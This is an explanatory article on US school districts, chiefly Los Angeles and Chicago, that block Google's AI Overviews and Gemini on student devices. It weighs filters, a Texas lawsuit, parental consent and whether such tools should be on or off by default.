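The Los Angeles school district had disabled AI Mode on students' school devices at the start of the year. On Friday 13 November, members of a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens LA, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared too. The district made no formal announcement, and parents confirmed the change by sending videos of their children's screens to the group. When asked, the district called it a temporary suspension to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". The district probably made the change with another company's filtering software.

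Chicago's position was not fully settled. In November the district was blocking generative AI on student accounts despite Google's warning, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*. TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) summarized the district's attitude in its title. Parents wanted to go further, and Focal News' *Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum* (2026) reported their demand for a three-year moratorium on classroom AI.

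According to *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026), Ed Wagner, the Chicago school district's chief information officer, told a school board committee on 3 December that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then block AI summaries across the district. He had also begun talking to other search companies, which he did not name, so the district was preparing to leave Google Search if it could not keep it without the AI. District leaders said nothing about a moratorium.

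*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) gives an example of what the filters remove. A student who searches for "mitochondria" first sees an AI Overview with a diagram and a short list of mitochondria's functions, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. With a filter, the student would have to open one of those pages and find the functions there. The districts want students to spend the few extra minutes and do the reading that this requires.

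Filters work only on school devices, so a student can still read the AI summaries on a phone. A filter that recognises the AI box by its position or code may also fail when Google redesigns the page, and the district may not find out until a student reports it. Districts are asking Google for a permanent way to turn the summaries off. Altavena reports that software companies are meanwhile competing to sell districts a workaround.

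Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that students can still do internet research without Google Search, but a district has to check another search engine's AI features, privacy practices and fit with its other systems before switching. Chicago would have the same problem again if the replacement had its own AI summaries.

Parents sued Google in Texas on 1 December. If they win, the court could settle the matter for everyone, though a ruling could take years. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations bringing the case, alleges that Google used its monopoly position to coerce schools and cites the Search policy as an example. Lawmakers have also called for investigations of Google, according to an Associated Press report published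 by ABC News.

### On, off, or all or nothing?

The August default did little for districts where nobody has time to decide on new tools, because it reached only schools that had already turned on Gemini or Gemini Notebook. Those districts are the basis of the equal-access argument for leaving a tool on by default, which is fair if the tool works. A small district may have one person running its accounts, and students may never get a tool that this person must first turn on.

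Turning a product off by default can take away a tool that schools rely on. In early 2027, a school whose administrator misses Google's messages could lose its main search engine in the middle of the school year. Students need a search engine more often than they need a chatbot, so an off default that is cautious for a chatbot can be disruptive for Search.

The need to prepare teachers is a reason to keep the student tools off by default. If an administrator has to turn on Guided Learning, the school can first decide which classes will use it and who will read the transcripts. A tool that is on by default leaves teachers no time to prepare. Even a deliberate choice doesn't guarantee that teachers are ready, as Miami introduced Gemini before it had trained most of them.

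Parental consent is a stronger reason. Letting a school consent for the parents of children under 13 makes sense if someone at the school has thought about the tool, and a setting nobody has changed is poor evidence of that. Under the November plan an administrator has to act, so parents have a decision they can question and someone to ask about it.

Parents do not get a choice of their own, though the lawyers in the Texas case argue that they should. A district can already go some way towards this by putting students whose parents object into a group with Gemini off. It could also group students by age, because a single setting for the whole district cannot follow Common Sense Media's advice. The organization recommends no AI for children up to five, direct supervision from six to 12, and independent use from 13 only with clear rules and regular check-ins.

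Critics also see a commercial motive. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, said Google's technology in schools is about "developing lifetime brand loyalty". *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an education technology critic who could see a business reason for the Search policy but asked, "from a pure learning angle, why?"

Google gives schools most of these tools free, and it benefits if children grow up using Gemini. The tools can still be good, just as a textbook can be good when its publisher profits from it. But Google's interest is a good reason not to let it choose the default, because it gains from every student who starts using a product and loses little if the student learns less. Google partly accepts this in its November change, which turns Gemini off by default. People tend to leave settings alone, so Google will probably lose some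 young users.

The Search policy is harder to defend. Common Sense Media's testers gave 180 homework assignments to the AI features in Search, which completed all of them, and the organisation rated these features worse than the Gemini chatbot. Yet schools can refuse the chatbot without losing anything else, but they can't refuse the AI summaries without giving up the whole search engine. Equal access doesn't justify that, since every student could use Search before the summaries existed. A separate control for AI answers in Search, off until a school turns it on, would let New York keep its restriction without losing the search engine, and Utah's schools could still turn the answers on.
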